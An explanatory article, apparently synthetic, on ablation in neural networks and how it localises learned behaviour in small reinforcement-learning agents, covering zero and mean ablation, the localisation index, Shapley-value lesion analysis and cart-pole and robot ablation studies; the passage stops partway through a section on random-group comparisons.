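# Ablation and the localisation of learned behaviour in small reinforcement-learning networks

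## Ablation, trained agents and what "localised" means

Ablation is a way of finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. An experimenter disables one part, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how the network's output or behaviour changes. Neuroscientists call the same kind of damage in a brain a lesion, and much of the reasoning about ablation comes from their field. In an agent (a network that plays a game or crosses a maze, for example), ablation can show whether a learned behaviour depends on a few identifiable parts or on the network as a whole. Researchers call the behaviour localised if it depends on a few parts.

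Machine-learning engineers also use "ablation" to mean training a new system without one of its design features. The new network can learn to do the job another way, so this experiment reveals little about how any particular network works. Below, "ablation" always means damaging a network after training, without letting it relearn.

### Policy, reward and return

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, then receives a new observation and a single number called the reward. The policy is the function from the agent's observations to its actions. Here, a neural network computes the policy. It takes in numbers describing the observation and outputs a probability for each available action, for example 0.7 for "forward", 0.2 for "left" and 0.1 for "right".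 The agent then samples its next action from these probabilities.

Many tasks run in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a goal, dies or runs out of time. The return is the total reward over an episode. Murphy's general form lets later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. $G_t$ is also called the reward-to-go, because it counts only the rewards the agent has yet to collect. With $\gamma = 1$, $G_t$ at the first step is the plain total of the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the goal, an agent that arrives in 15 steps gets 0.86 and one that takes 17 gets 0.84, so training favours the shorter route.

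Return is a coarse measure of an ablation's effect. An agent that spins on the spot and one that walks to the wrong door may both score zero, though the damage is quite different. One wrong move also changes every later observation, so an ablation that alters one action in twenty can eliminate the return. It therefore helps to measure the behaviour being studied as well, or to compare action probabilities before and after ablation on a fixed set of observations.

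### Three kinds of trained agent

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), trains an agent directly from reward. The agent acts under its current policy for a while, and gradient steps then make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. A clipping rule removes any gain from moving an action's probability far from its old value (by more than 20 per cent, in the best-scoring setting), which keeps one batch of experience from ruining the policy. For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues used a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, few enough for an experimenter to ablate every hidden unit in turn.

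Evolutionary algorithms can also train networks, without using gradients. A program generates many networks, lets each one play, keeps and recombines the high scorers, adds random changes and repeats. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used a version that alters the wiring as well as the connection strengths, and obtained a 19-neuron network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human. It played poorly, but well enough to show that it had learned something an ablation could remove.

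Imitators learn from recordings. The main example, from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), is the decision transformer, which uses the transformer architecture behind language models. As *Decision Titan* (2026) describes it, each recorded episode becomes a sequence that interleaves reward-to-go, observation and action, so a context of $k$ time steps covers $3k$ items. Training adjusts the network to predict the recorded actions. To run it, the operator specifies a desired return, and the network outputs the actions it predicts for an episode with that return.

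How a network was trained affects what an ablation result can mean. PPO and evolution shape a network according to the return its own actions earn. A decision transformer trained on someone else's recorded play never acts during training; it learns which actions went with which observations and returns. A reward-trained network and an imitator could make identical moves, but the same sort of component may not carry the behaviour in both. The imitator has the practical advantage of a prediction loss, which measures how badly its predictions match the recorded actions, so an experimenter can ablate a part and measure the change in loss without running any episodes.

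### Components

A component is whatever the experimenter treats as one removable unit. The smallest usual choice is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Convolutional networks, which are common when the observation is an image, apply each small filter at every position to produce a map of outputs called a channel. Ablating a channel sets its whole map to zero or another constant.

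A transformer has two main kinds of component. An attention head copies information from some positions in the sequence to others. An MLP layer (from "multilayer perceptron") then processes each position separately, using neurons of the ordinary sort. Both write to the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe as a communication channel running through the whole model. Each head or MLP layer reads the stream, computes something and adds its output back in, so the stream at the end is a sum:

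$$\text{final stream} = \text{input} + \text{outputs of all heads} + \text{outputs of all MLP layers}$$

Ablating a head to zero removes one term from that sum. It can also change later terms, because every later component takes the altered stream as input. An experimenter can also ablate a single direction in the stream, meaning one particular combination of its numbers, and leave the rest unchanged.

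What counts as "few" components depends on what is counted as a component. The language models that Li and Subramani studied contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, or between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A behaviour may depend on only one of 234 components, but if that component is an MLP layer, it may contain thousands of neurons.

### Zero and mean ablation

To disable a component, the experimenter replaces its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a chosen set of inputs. A small invented example shows how much the two can differ.

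Suppose a unit in a maze agent outputs 4 when the way ahead is clear and 6 when there is a wall. Both cases are equally common, so its average output is 5. Two later units receive this value. One makes the agent turn when the value exceeds 5.5. The other lets the agent move only when the value exceeds 3, which is always the case in normal running.

| Unit's output | Turns at walls | Moves |
|---|---|---|
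| Intact (4 or 6) | yes | yes |
| Mean ablation (5) | no | yes |
| Zero ablation (0) | no | no |

The agent walks into walls when the output is fixed at 5 and stands still when it is fixed at 0. The unit carries no information about whether to move, but a later unit had come to depend on its output never being small. Someone who had only tried zeroing might therefore wrongly report that the unit drives movement. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives this kind of shift in effective bias as one reason why ablations of attention heads are hard to interpret in models that also have MLP layers.

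Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the later layers treat the input as some other input, or as something unlike anything in training. In the maze example, both ablations delete the same information about walls, and the standing still is entirely due to spoofing. To estimate how much spoofing occurs in practice, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage and compared that damage with the damage from the usual methods, on a task where GPT-2-small, an early language model, has to supply the right name at the end of a sentence. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1 per cent of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0 per cent of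 the loss from mean ablation. No constant carries information about the current input, so the excess loss can't be deletion, and most of the loss from zero ablation on this task came from using zero as the replacement value.

Mean ablation is often less damaging than zero ablation in transformers, but not in all networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing channels in convolutional image classifiers was significantly less damaging than setting them to their means. This is probably because many units in such networks output exactly zero much of the time, which makes zero a more typical value than the mean. In the small image classifiers of *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), the better method depended on the layer and on how the network was regularised in training.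 A result that holds under both kinds of ablation is much stronger evidence than a result from one.

### Necessary, sufficient, specific

"The behaviour is localised in X" can mean that X is necessary (removing it removes the behaviour), sufficient (keeping only X preserves the behaviour) or specific (removing X leaves other behaviours intact). These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others.

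A hypothetical agent has two behaviours, fetching a key and avoiding lava, and its network has two components, A and B. The table lists four ways the network could work, with A's role in fetching the key in each case.

| What each behaviour needs | Key, A removed | Lava, A removed | Key, only A kept | For the key, A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key: both A and B. Lava: A | lost | lost | lost | necessary only |
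| Key: either A or B. Lava: A | kept | lost | kept | sufficient only |
| Key: B. Lava: B | kept | kept | lost | specific only |
| Key: A. Lava: B | lost | kept | kept | all three |

In the top row, A might be the part that decodes the image, without which the agent can do nothing. In the second row, the components are redundant. Either can do the job, so removing A alone causes no loss. In the third row, A is idle. Removing an idle component leaves every behaviour intact, so specificity is worthless by itself.

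Real measurements come in degrees, and any large enough hole in a network will hurt. Li and Subramani therefore compare the removal of a circuit (their term for the set of components that seem responsible for a task) with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types. Their measure of necessity is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

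If a model scores 80 per cent intact, 70 per cent with a random set removed and 30 per cent with the circuit removed, necessity is 0.5. Excluded loss, which comes later in this account, measures necessity by prediction loss.

Li and Subramani found that a circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Across five language models and six tasks, circuits made of heads and MLP layers were clearly necessary for every task except a test of Boolean logic. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as ablating its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points respectively. However, the neurons that mattered varied from one example of a task to the next, and those common to at least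 half the examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. These language models have billions of parameters, and a small agent may well be more neatly organised. Even so, an experimenter who removes one head and records the loss of one behaviour has tested whether the head is necessary for that behaviour, but not whether it is specific to it.

Sufficiency is the hardest of these claims to test fairly, because keeping only X means ablating everything else at once, and any of the ablated components can then cause spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the reduced model had to retain more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The same components can therefore pass or fail a sufficiency test depending on which values replace the ablated ones.

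### Double dissociation

Suppose removing A abolishes key-fetching but leaves lava-avoidance intact. This alone doesn't establish a special link between A and the key, because fetching the key may just be harder, in which case almost any damage would impair it first. Neuropsychologists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, which Fakhar and Hilgetag define as a lesion to one region impairing behaviour X but not Y, and a lesion to a different region impairing Y but not X. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, since the more fragile behaviour should suffer first in each case.

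The classic human case is aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes people with Broca's aphasia as speaking with effort and poor grammar but understanding relatively well, and people with Wernicke's aphasia as speaking fluently but making little sense. Lesion studies link grammar to the left inferior frontal gyrus and meaning to regions of the temporal lobe, though the separation is partial.

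The bottom row of the table above is a double dissociation, because removing B would disrupt lava-avoidance but not the key behaviour. In a network with only two components, this shows that each is necessary and sufficient for its own behaviour. If both behaviours also need a third component, C, the double dissociation between A and B still holds, but A is no longer sufficient for the key behaviour.

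Fakhar and Hilgetag also point out that a double dissociation still relies on removing one thing at a time, so it can miss a part whose job another part takes over or whose effect depends on what else is intact. In their Space Invaders agent, removing one neuron and all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection in the network.

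## Lesions in evolved agents and the first localisation index, 2000–2005

Around 2000, researchers in Jerusalem and Tel Aviv evolved small neural networks to control simulated foragers and worked out by hand how several of the networks functioned. They then used the same kind of network to test a method for turning lesion results into numbers. Because they had already studied such networks, they knew roughly what answer a good method should give.

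### Foragers with a command neuron

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, placed each agent in a walled grid of 30 by 30 cells. In the grid, 250 items of poison were scattered at random, and 30 items of food lay in a 10-by-10 zone in the south-west corner. An agent lived for 150 steps, and its score was the food it had eaten minus the poison, divided by 30. It could sense its own cell and the three cells ahead, but it could tell food from poison only when standing on the item. Some agents also received their coordinates in the grid.

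Each network had 15 to 50 neurons. A few carried the sensor readings, four drove the motors, and the rest were interneurons, which sit between the two. Every neuron except the sensory ones was either on or off at each step and took input from all the other neurons. The networks were recurrent, meaning that activity at one step fed into the next, so they could hold a memory. Evolution ran for 10,000 to 30,000 generations of 100 agents each.

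Successful agents switched between two modes. When exploring, an agent moved in straight lines and ignored anything off to the side. When grazing, it turned to inspect nearby items and stayed within a small area. The experimenters fixed the activity of one neuron after another and found that a single interneuron, which they called the command neuron, controlled the switch. Holding it on made the agent explore regardless of its location, and holding it off made it graze. One agent without coordinates normally took 24 steps to return to the food zone after leaving it. It took 94 steps with the command neuron held on and 15 with it held off.

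In that kind of agent, the command neuron worked as a short-term memory. Eating switched it off, and it came back on at random a few steps later, so an agent that kept finding food kept grazing. In agents that had access to their coordinates, the command neuron responded to position instead. When the experimenters moved the food zone, the neuron's activity still followed the old location and the agents scored close to zero. Both kinds of agent used a single neuron as the switch, but the computations that controlled it were quite different.

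Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also applied mean ablation to one agent, fixing each interneuron at its average activity. Only fixing the command neuron significantly changed the score. The ability to tell food from poison survived any manipulation of the interneurons, because it relied on direct connections from sensory to motor neurons. The command neuron was therefore necessary for good foraging, but removing it left at least one other ability intact.

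The other interneurons mattered as a group, although no single one mattered much. Their combined activity drove the memory by supplying the fluctuations that switched the command neuron back on. The experimenters could describe the network roughly by merging these interneurons into one constant neuron, but they warned that a network actually built that way would not work.

When the food zone lay in the middle of the grid instead of against a wall, agents evolved to search along diagonals. These agents still appeared to switch modes, but no single command neuron was responsible, so Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, attributes the switch to a command neuron "or a few such neurons". The task therefore affected how localised the behaviour was, even among small networks evolved in the same way.

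### Fitting contributions to lesion data

To measure the importance of neurons that work in groups, an experimenter has to lesion groups of them. It is hard to reduce the results of hundreds of group lesions to one number per neuron. In *Who Does What?* (2000), Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin proposed the Performance Prediction Algorithm to do this.

Let $m$ be a list with one entry per neuron, 1 if the neuron is intact and 0 if it is lesioned. Let $P_m$ be the network's performance in that condition, as a fraction of its intact performance. Each neuron $i$ has a contribution $c_i$, so $m \cdot c$ is the sum of the contributions of the intact neurons. A function $f$ converts this sum into a predicted performance. The algorithm looks for the $c$ and $f$ with the smallest average squared error over all $2^N$ possible lesions of $N$ neurons:

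$$E = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_m \left[f(m \cdot c) - P_m\right]^2$$

Two constraints apply. The absolute values of the contributions must add up to 1, and $f$ must never decrease, on the assumption that performance falls as more important neurons go. In practice the experimenter runs only a small sample of the possible lesions and fits $c$ and $f$ to those:

1. Lesion random sets of neurons and record the performance after each.
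2. Start from random contributions $c$.
3. Keep $c$ fixed and fit $f$. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the measured points, and a spline then smooths it.
4. Keep $f$ fixed and adjust $c$ by training a one-neuron network, with $m$ as its input, $c$ as its weights and $f$ as its output function. Rescale $c$ so that its absolute values again add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.

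Telling a redundant neuron from an essential one requires the shape of $f$ as well as the contributions. Suppose two neurons have contributions of 0.5 each. If either neuron can do the whole job, these contributions predict every lesion correctly, provided that $f$ has already reached 1 when the sum is 0.5. If the job needs both neurons, the same contributions are correct, provided that $f$ stays at 0 until the sum exceeds 0.5.

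### The localisation index

If a task is spread perfectly evenly over the network, every neuron has the same contribution. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues therefore defined localisation as the distance from that even state, measured by the standard deviation of the contributions:

$$L = \frac{\text{std}(c)}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}}$$

The denominator is the largest possible standard deviation, which occurs when one neuron has a contribution of 1 and the others have 0. $L$ is therefore 0 when all neurons contribute equally and 1 when only one neuron contributes.

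For four neurons with $c = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, the mean is 0.25, and the deviations from it are 0.45 once and −0.15 three times. The mean of their squares is 0.0675, so the standard deviation is 0.26. The largest possible standard deviation for four neurons is $\sqrt{3/16} = 0.43$. Dividing the unrounded values gives $L = 0.60$.

Values in the middle of the scale are hard to read without a reference point. If $k$ neurons out of $N$ share the work equally and the rest do nothing, the formula reduces to

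$$L = \sqrt{\frac{N/k - 1}{N - 1}}$$

In a network of ten neurons, $L$ is 0.67 when two neurons share all the contribution equally and 0.41 when four do. Most people would call the two-neuron case localised, but it is a third of the way down the scale. For networks that perform several tasks, the algorithm fits a separate set of contributions to each task, and the network's localisation is the average $L$ over its tasks.

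### Two tests of the method

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues wired the first test network by hand from ten neurons. They included redundant neurons, a feedback loop, and a pair of neurons that together switched another neuron into a responsive state, because simpler methods fail on these features. They used the activity of neuron 10 as the measure of the network's performance.

Lesioning one neuron at a time failed to detect the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, which were involved in redundant interactions. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave neuron 9 a high score although it had no effect on the output. The fitted contributions avoided both errors and also detected the slight effect of the feedback from neuron 10. The fit needed only 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion sets. On a test set of 230 lesions that ranged from no damage to total damage, its predictions had a correlation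 of 0.998 with the actual performance.

The experimenters knew the wiring, so this is good evidence that single lesions miss redundant parts. It is weaker evidence that 64 lesions would be enough in other systems. According to the paper, systems with more redundancy should need larger samples with more varied degrees of damage.

The second test used three evolved foragers. The method gave $L$ values of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, and assigned the command neuron a high contribution in all three. Its predictions were again accurate, with correlations above 0.99 on 100 test lesions per agent. The first agent received its coordinates, and its motor neurons had almost no contribution. The other two relied on feedback from their motor neurons to maintain their memory, and the method assigned those neurons substantial contributions.

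The plotted contributions cover ten neurons in each of the first two agents and about twice as many in the third. With these counts, the formula for equal contributors converts the three values of $L$ to roughly 2.6, 4.8 and 3.9 equally important neurons. Foraging therefore depended on several neurons, even though a command neuron controlled the switch.

The numbers also depend on two choices the experimenters made. First, they cut the motor neurons' signals to the rest of the network but left their control of the motors intact, because they wanted to know what these neurons added to the computation. Silencing the neurons completely would have stopped the agent from moving or eating, so all four would have looked important. Second, they fitted one set of contributions per agent, which describes the agent's performance as a whole. A measure of the switch alone, such as how often the agent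 turns towards nearby items, might well have given a higher $L$.

### From fitted contributions to Shapley values

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, extended the approach, calling it functional contribution analysis. As before, they chose the contributions that best predicted performance after multiple lesions. In evolved agents, the contributions were stable and gave significantly better predictions than single lesions did. They also treated individual connections as components and used the results to identify those that contributed most to performance.

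However, contributions can predict performance well without being meaningful. In the example of two neurons that can each do the whole job, contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data perfectly, but so do 0.3 and 0.7 if $f$ reaches 1 by the time the sum is 0.3. The same lesion data can therefore give an $L$ of 0 or 0.4. This ambiguity is worst when performance jumps between a few levels. Graded performance and many lesion sets constrain the fit much more, which may explain why the evolved agents gave stable values.

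For other networks, no exact fit exists. Suppose a network has two backup pathways, one made of neurons 1 and 2 and the other of neurons 3 and 4, and the behaviour works if either pathway is intact. Keeping only 1 and 2 or only 3 and 4 preserves the behaviour, but keeping only 1 and 3 or only 2 and 4 does not. The two working pairs have the same total contribution as the two failing pairs, since each total includes all four neurons. At least one failing pair must therefore have a sum at least as high as that of a working pair, so no non-decreasing $f$ can predict both correctly.

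In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) replaced the fitted contributions with the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among partners who earn different amounts in different combinations. The method treats a network's components as the partners and its performance as the proceeds.

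Imagine that every component starts out ablated, and that the experimenter restores them one at a time in a random order. Each restoration changes the performance by some amount. A component's Shapley value is the average change that it brings, over all possible orders. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, write $v(S)$ for the performance when only the components in the set $S$ are intact, with $v = 0$ when none are. The value of component $i$ among $n$ components is then

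$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\right]$$

where $R$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders and $S_i(R)$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in the order $R$.

The definition contains no function $f$ to fit, and it gives exactly one answer for given values of $v$. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values add up to the intact performance, interchangeable components get equal values, a component that never changes performance gets 0, and when two performance measures are added together, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two measures.

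When two units are fully redundant, either one gives full performance (1) on its own, so single lesions give both a score of 0. The Shapley value averages each unit's contribution over the two orders in which they can be restored. The unit restored first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each unit averages 0.5.

Removing one component from an intact network measures only the change it makes when added last, which tests whether it is necessary. The change it makes when added first, as the only intact component, tests whether it is sufficient. The Shapley value averages these two cases with all those in between, so it also credits components that are sufficient but not necessary. In the Space Invaders network of the previous section, for example, the neuron that seemed unimportant when Fakhar and Hilgetag removed it alone had the highest Shapley value.

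### What an equal split hides

A reader can't recover necessity and sufficiency from their average. The table compares the redundant pair with two other networks, one in which both units are needed and one in which each unit independently supplies half of the performance.

| How A and B work | Loss when A alone is removed | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
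| Both are needed | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 0.5 in all three rows, even though disabling the behaviour requires removing both units in the first network and only one in the second. The localisation index has the same weakness when computed from Shapley values. Ten neurons that can each do a job alone get 0.1 each, and so do ten neurons that can do it only together. $L$ is 0 for both networks, although the first contains ten complete copies of the mechanism and the second has one mechanism spread over ten neurons.

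The last column uses a remedy that Kaufman and colleagues describe. They calculate the Shapley value of the two units treated as one, then subtract the value each has when the other is ablated to get the interaction between them. For the redundant pair, the joint value is 1 and each unit is worth 1 without the other, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If both units are needed, each is worth 0 without the other, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

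A negative interaction does not always mean redundancy, where one neuron can stand in for another. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which biologists had used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and measured how well it found its way to chemicals. The neuron pair called ASE contributed most to this behaviour, while the pair called ASH made a negative contribution, meaning that on average the worm did better without it. The two pairs had a negative interaction for three of the four chemicals reported, which the paper attributes to each pair suppressing the other's effect.

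The other method in the same paper gives more detail by expressing performance as a sum of terms, one for each combination of components. In the paper's example, DNA repair in yeast, the components are five genes and the performance is survival under ultraviolet light. Every term in the simplified formula has the gene *RAD18* as a factor, so predicted survival is zero without it, whichever other genes are intact. This shows that *RAD18* is necessary more clearly than a single contribution value could. However, the full formula is long, with 32 terms for five genes, and would have 1,024 for ten.

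The number of experiments grows just as fast. A twenty-neuron network has over a million possible lesion sets, and each may take many episodes to score. Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model on the lesions they had and used it to predict the rest. For the worm they had 31 of the 256 combinations, and the model explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in results held out from its training. The Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors tend to cancel in the average, but only if the model has no systematic bias. Experimenters can also sample the orders at random, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced versions for larger networks and tested them on foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What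 in Deep Learning?*, extended the method to networks that produce text or images, mapping each unit's contributions to the different parts of the output.

An experimenter who already suspects a particular group of components can save computation by removing the whole group at once, as excluded loss does. If the group includes every redundant copy, the behaviour disappears, and there is no need to calculate each component's share of the effect. But if one copy is left out, the behaviour survives and the group looks unimportant, just as a single redundant neuron does.

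## Ablation in trained control and game-playing networks, 2018–2022

The evolved foragers had so few neurons that experimenters could lesion them in many combinations. Around 2018, researchers started to ablate networks trained by reinforcement learning to control robots and simulated machines. These networks had hundreds of units per layer, too many to test every combination, so researchers ablated blocks of units, usually one block at a time.

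### Ten groups in a robot controller

Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. The policy network took in an image and output three numbers for how far to move forward, move sideways and turn. They trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a second network, the critic, learns to estimate an action's return, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates.

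The researchers divided the network's second-to-last layer into ten groups of neighbouring units and zeroed one group at a time. They recorded the damaged network's sideways and turning outputs for 24 fixed images rather than using it to drive the robot. They left out the forward output, which hardly varied. Each ablation therefore produced a list of 48 numbers, and repeating the ablations on five networks, each trained from scratch, produced 50 lists.

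The k-means algorithm then sorted the 50 lists into clusters of similar effects. Six clusters fitted best. Each included ablations from at least four of the five training runs, and three included ablations from all five. Lillian and colleagues concluded that networks from separate training runs develop regions with the same functions, much as brains do.

The recurrence of similar effects across the five networks is weak evidence for six distinct functions. Dividing the 50 lists into six clusters puts about eight in each. Eight lists drawn at random would come from 4.3 different trainings on average, close to the reported figure of about 4.5. This even spread shows that the five networks responded to damage in a similar range of ways, which would also be true if the effects varied smoothly, without separate types. The evidence for types depends on how well the clusters separate. Their silhouette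 score was 0.309, on a scale where 1 means tight, distant clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. Six clusters scored much better than the other numbers tried, but they were still loose.

Effects might also recur simply because two outputs can shift in only a few ways (left or right, clockwise or anticlockwise, a lot or a little), which makes matches between networks likely. Each ablation pushed the output in one direction, whatever the image. Removing units that helped the robot take left-hand bends should matter mostly on images of left-hand bends, so a constant push looks more like spoofing, where the replacement value of zero differs from the units' usual output. Mean ablation would have removed most of that push and left the effects that depend on the image.

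A "region" of neighbouring units in a fully connected layer is an arbitrary sample of that layer. Every unit receives input from the whole layer before it, so two units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. The same kind of effect recurred across trainings, but in no common location.

### Swinging up and balancing

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, made a stronger claim about location. They used DDPG to train an agent on each of three tasks. In cart-pole balance, the agent moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright on it. In cart-pole swing-up, the pole starts hanging down, so the agent must swing it up before balancing it. In pendulum swing-up, the pole is attached to a fixed pivot instead of a cart. Each policy network had 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second.

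The experimenters zeroed a window of consecutive units, ran an episode, then moved the window along by ten units and repeated. They tried windows from 5 to 90 per cent of a layer. A 30 per cent window covers 120 units of the first layer and crosses it in 29 positions. They also report 29 ablations for the second layer. The table shows how ablation with 30 per cent windows affected the return.

| Task | First layer damaged | Second layer damaged |
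|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | most ablations harmful | nearly all very harmful |
| Pendulum swing-up | most ablations harmful | only a few very harmful |
| Cart-pole balance | no effect | nearly all very harmful |

Damaging the first layer did not impair the only task without a swing-up, and damaging the second did little to impair the only task without a cart. Meyes and colleagues therefore suggested that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. More generally, they concluded that swinging up, balancing and cart control are located in different parts of the network.

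The wiring of the networks makes it hard to accept that balancing happens outside the first layer. Information about the pole reaches the second layer only through the first, so the balancing agent must use its first layer. If it can lose 120 units there without harm, the other 280 must carry enough information to balance the pole. The 29 windows together cover the whole layer, so no single first-layer unit was necessary for balancing. Idle units can't fully explain this, because some windows must have removed units that were in use, and other units must have been able to do the same job. The experiment therefore found redundancy in the first layer.

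Spare capacity is a plausible source of this redundancy, because balancing is an easy task. The cart and pole behave almost linearly when the pole is close to upright. The best policy in *An Online Prediction Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2018) is a weighted sum of four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) plus random noise. In *Training Reinforcement Neurocontrollers Using the Polytope Algorithm*, a network with five hidden units and direct connections from input to output learned to balance a pole. A layer of 400 units has room for many copies of such a rule. Meyes and colleagues mention unused capacity and redundancy as reasons some ablations did no harm, but they don't consider either as an alternative to their claim about location.

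However, spare capacity doesn't explain the whole table, because swing-up doesn't need a large network either. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a network with two hidden layers of 20 units learned to swing a pole up and balance it, though its best policy needed half a swing more than a larger network's. The 280 units left after an ablation would have been plenty for a network trained at that size. But as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit in place. The damage depends on how training happened to distribute the work among the units, which can't be worked out from the size of the smallest network that could do the task.

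The number of active units can depend heavily on how a network is trained, even for the same game, so an easy game doesn't guarantee that many units will be idle. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) used PPO to train agents on the arcade game Pong, with a layer of 64 units after the convolutional layers. When Norton fixed the convolutional layers at random values and trained only the rest, between 1 and 11 of the 64 units were active. When the convolutional layers were also trained, 58 to 64 were active.

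The balancing agent's second layer is also a problem for the simple version of the explanation, because the task was just as easy when that layer was damaged. Zero ablation may explain the result. The second layer feeds directly into the output, so zeroing 30 per cent of it could add a constant push to every action. A constant push makes a cart drift along its rail, but a pendulum on a fixed pivot can't drift. This could make both cart tasks fragile and the pendulum task robust, even if no layer specialised in controlling carts. Meyes and colleagues didn't try mean ablation, which could have tested this.

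A better test of location would use a single agent that performs both behaviours and score each one separately. The cart-pole swing-up agent does both, and Meyes and colleagues describe two of its failures in detail, one after damage to the first layer and one after damage to the second. In both cases the agent swung the pole up, held it briefly and then dropped it. First-layer damage thus impaired balancing and left the swing-up largely intact, the opposite of what their claim predicts. Two examples are too few to establish where each behaviour is located, but they show the behaviours separately, whereas the return combines them into one number.

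The same agent provides better evidence of localisation within a layer. Zeroing first-layer units 100 to 119, or units 270 to 289, made it fail, while zeroing almost any other 20-unit window left the return close to normal. These groups are the same size and come from the same layer, and because the order of the units has no meaning, the other windows serve as a rough sample of random groups. But Meyes and colleagues trained only one agent per task, and they warn that their results may not apply to other networks.

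### Why a localisation claim needs random groups

The measure of necessity described earlier subtracts the damage done by removing a random set of components, and this correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose removing 20 units suspected of producing a behaviour from a layer of 100 cuts an agent's return from 100 to 40. If removing 20 random units from that layer usually cuts the return to about 45, the suspected units matter little more than others. If it usually leaves the return at 95, the behaviour depends far more on the suspected units than on others.

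Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) built this comparison into a general method and tested it on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. An algorithm first grouped units that were strongly connected to one another or whose activity rose and fell together. The researchers then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They matched the size because ablating a larger group tends to do more damage, and the layer because layers differ in how fragile they are, as the balancing agent's layers did.

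They defined two measures. The importance of a group $c$ is the accuracy lost when the experimenter removes it:

$$\text{importance}(c) = \text{Acc}(\text{intact}) - \text{Acc}(\text{without } c)$$

Coherence is the degree to which the units in a group deal with the same features of the input. One version calculates the accuracy lost on each class of image, $\Delta_i$, and takes the range:

$$\text{coherence}(c) = \max_i \Delta_i - \min_i \Delta_i$$

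If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 points on images of sevens and by 2 points on images of ones, the group's coherence is 28. Another version measures how strongly a single artificial image, optimised for the purpose, can activate the whole group.

An ordinary group has a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than all 19 of its random counterparts. A network contains many groups, so some will come top by luck. Hod and colleagues therefore combined the ranks of all $n$ groups into one number:

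$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

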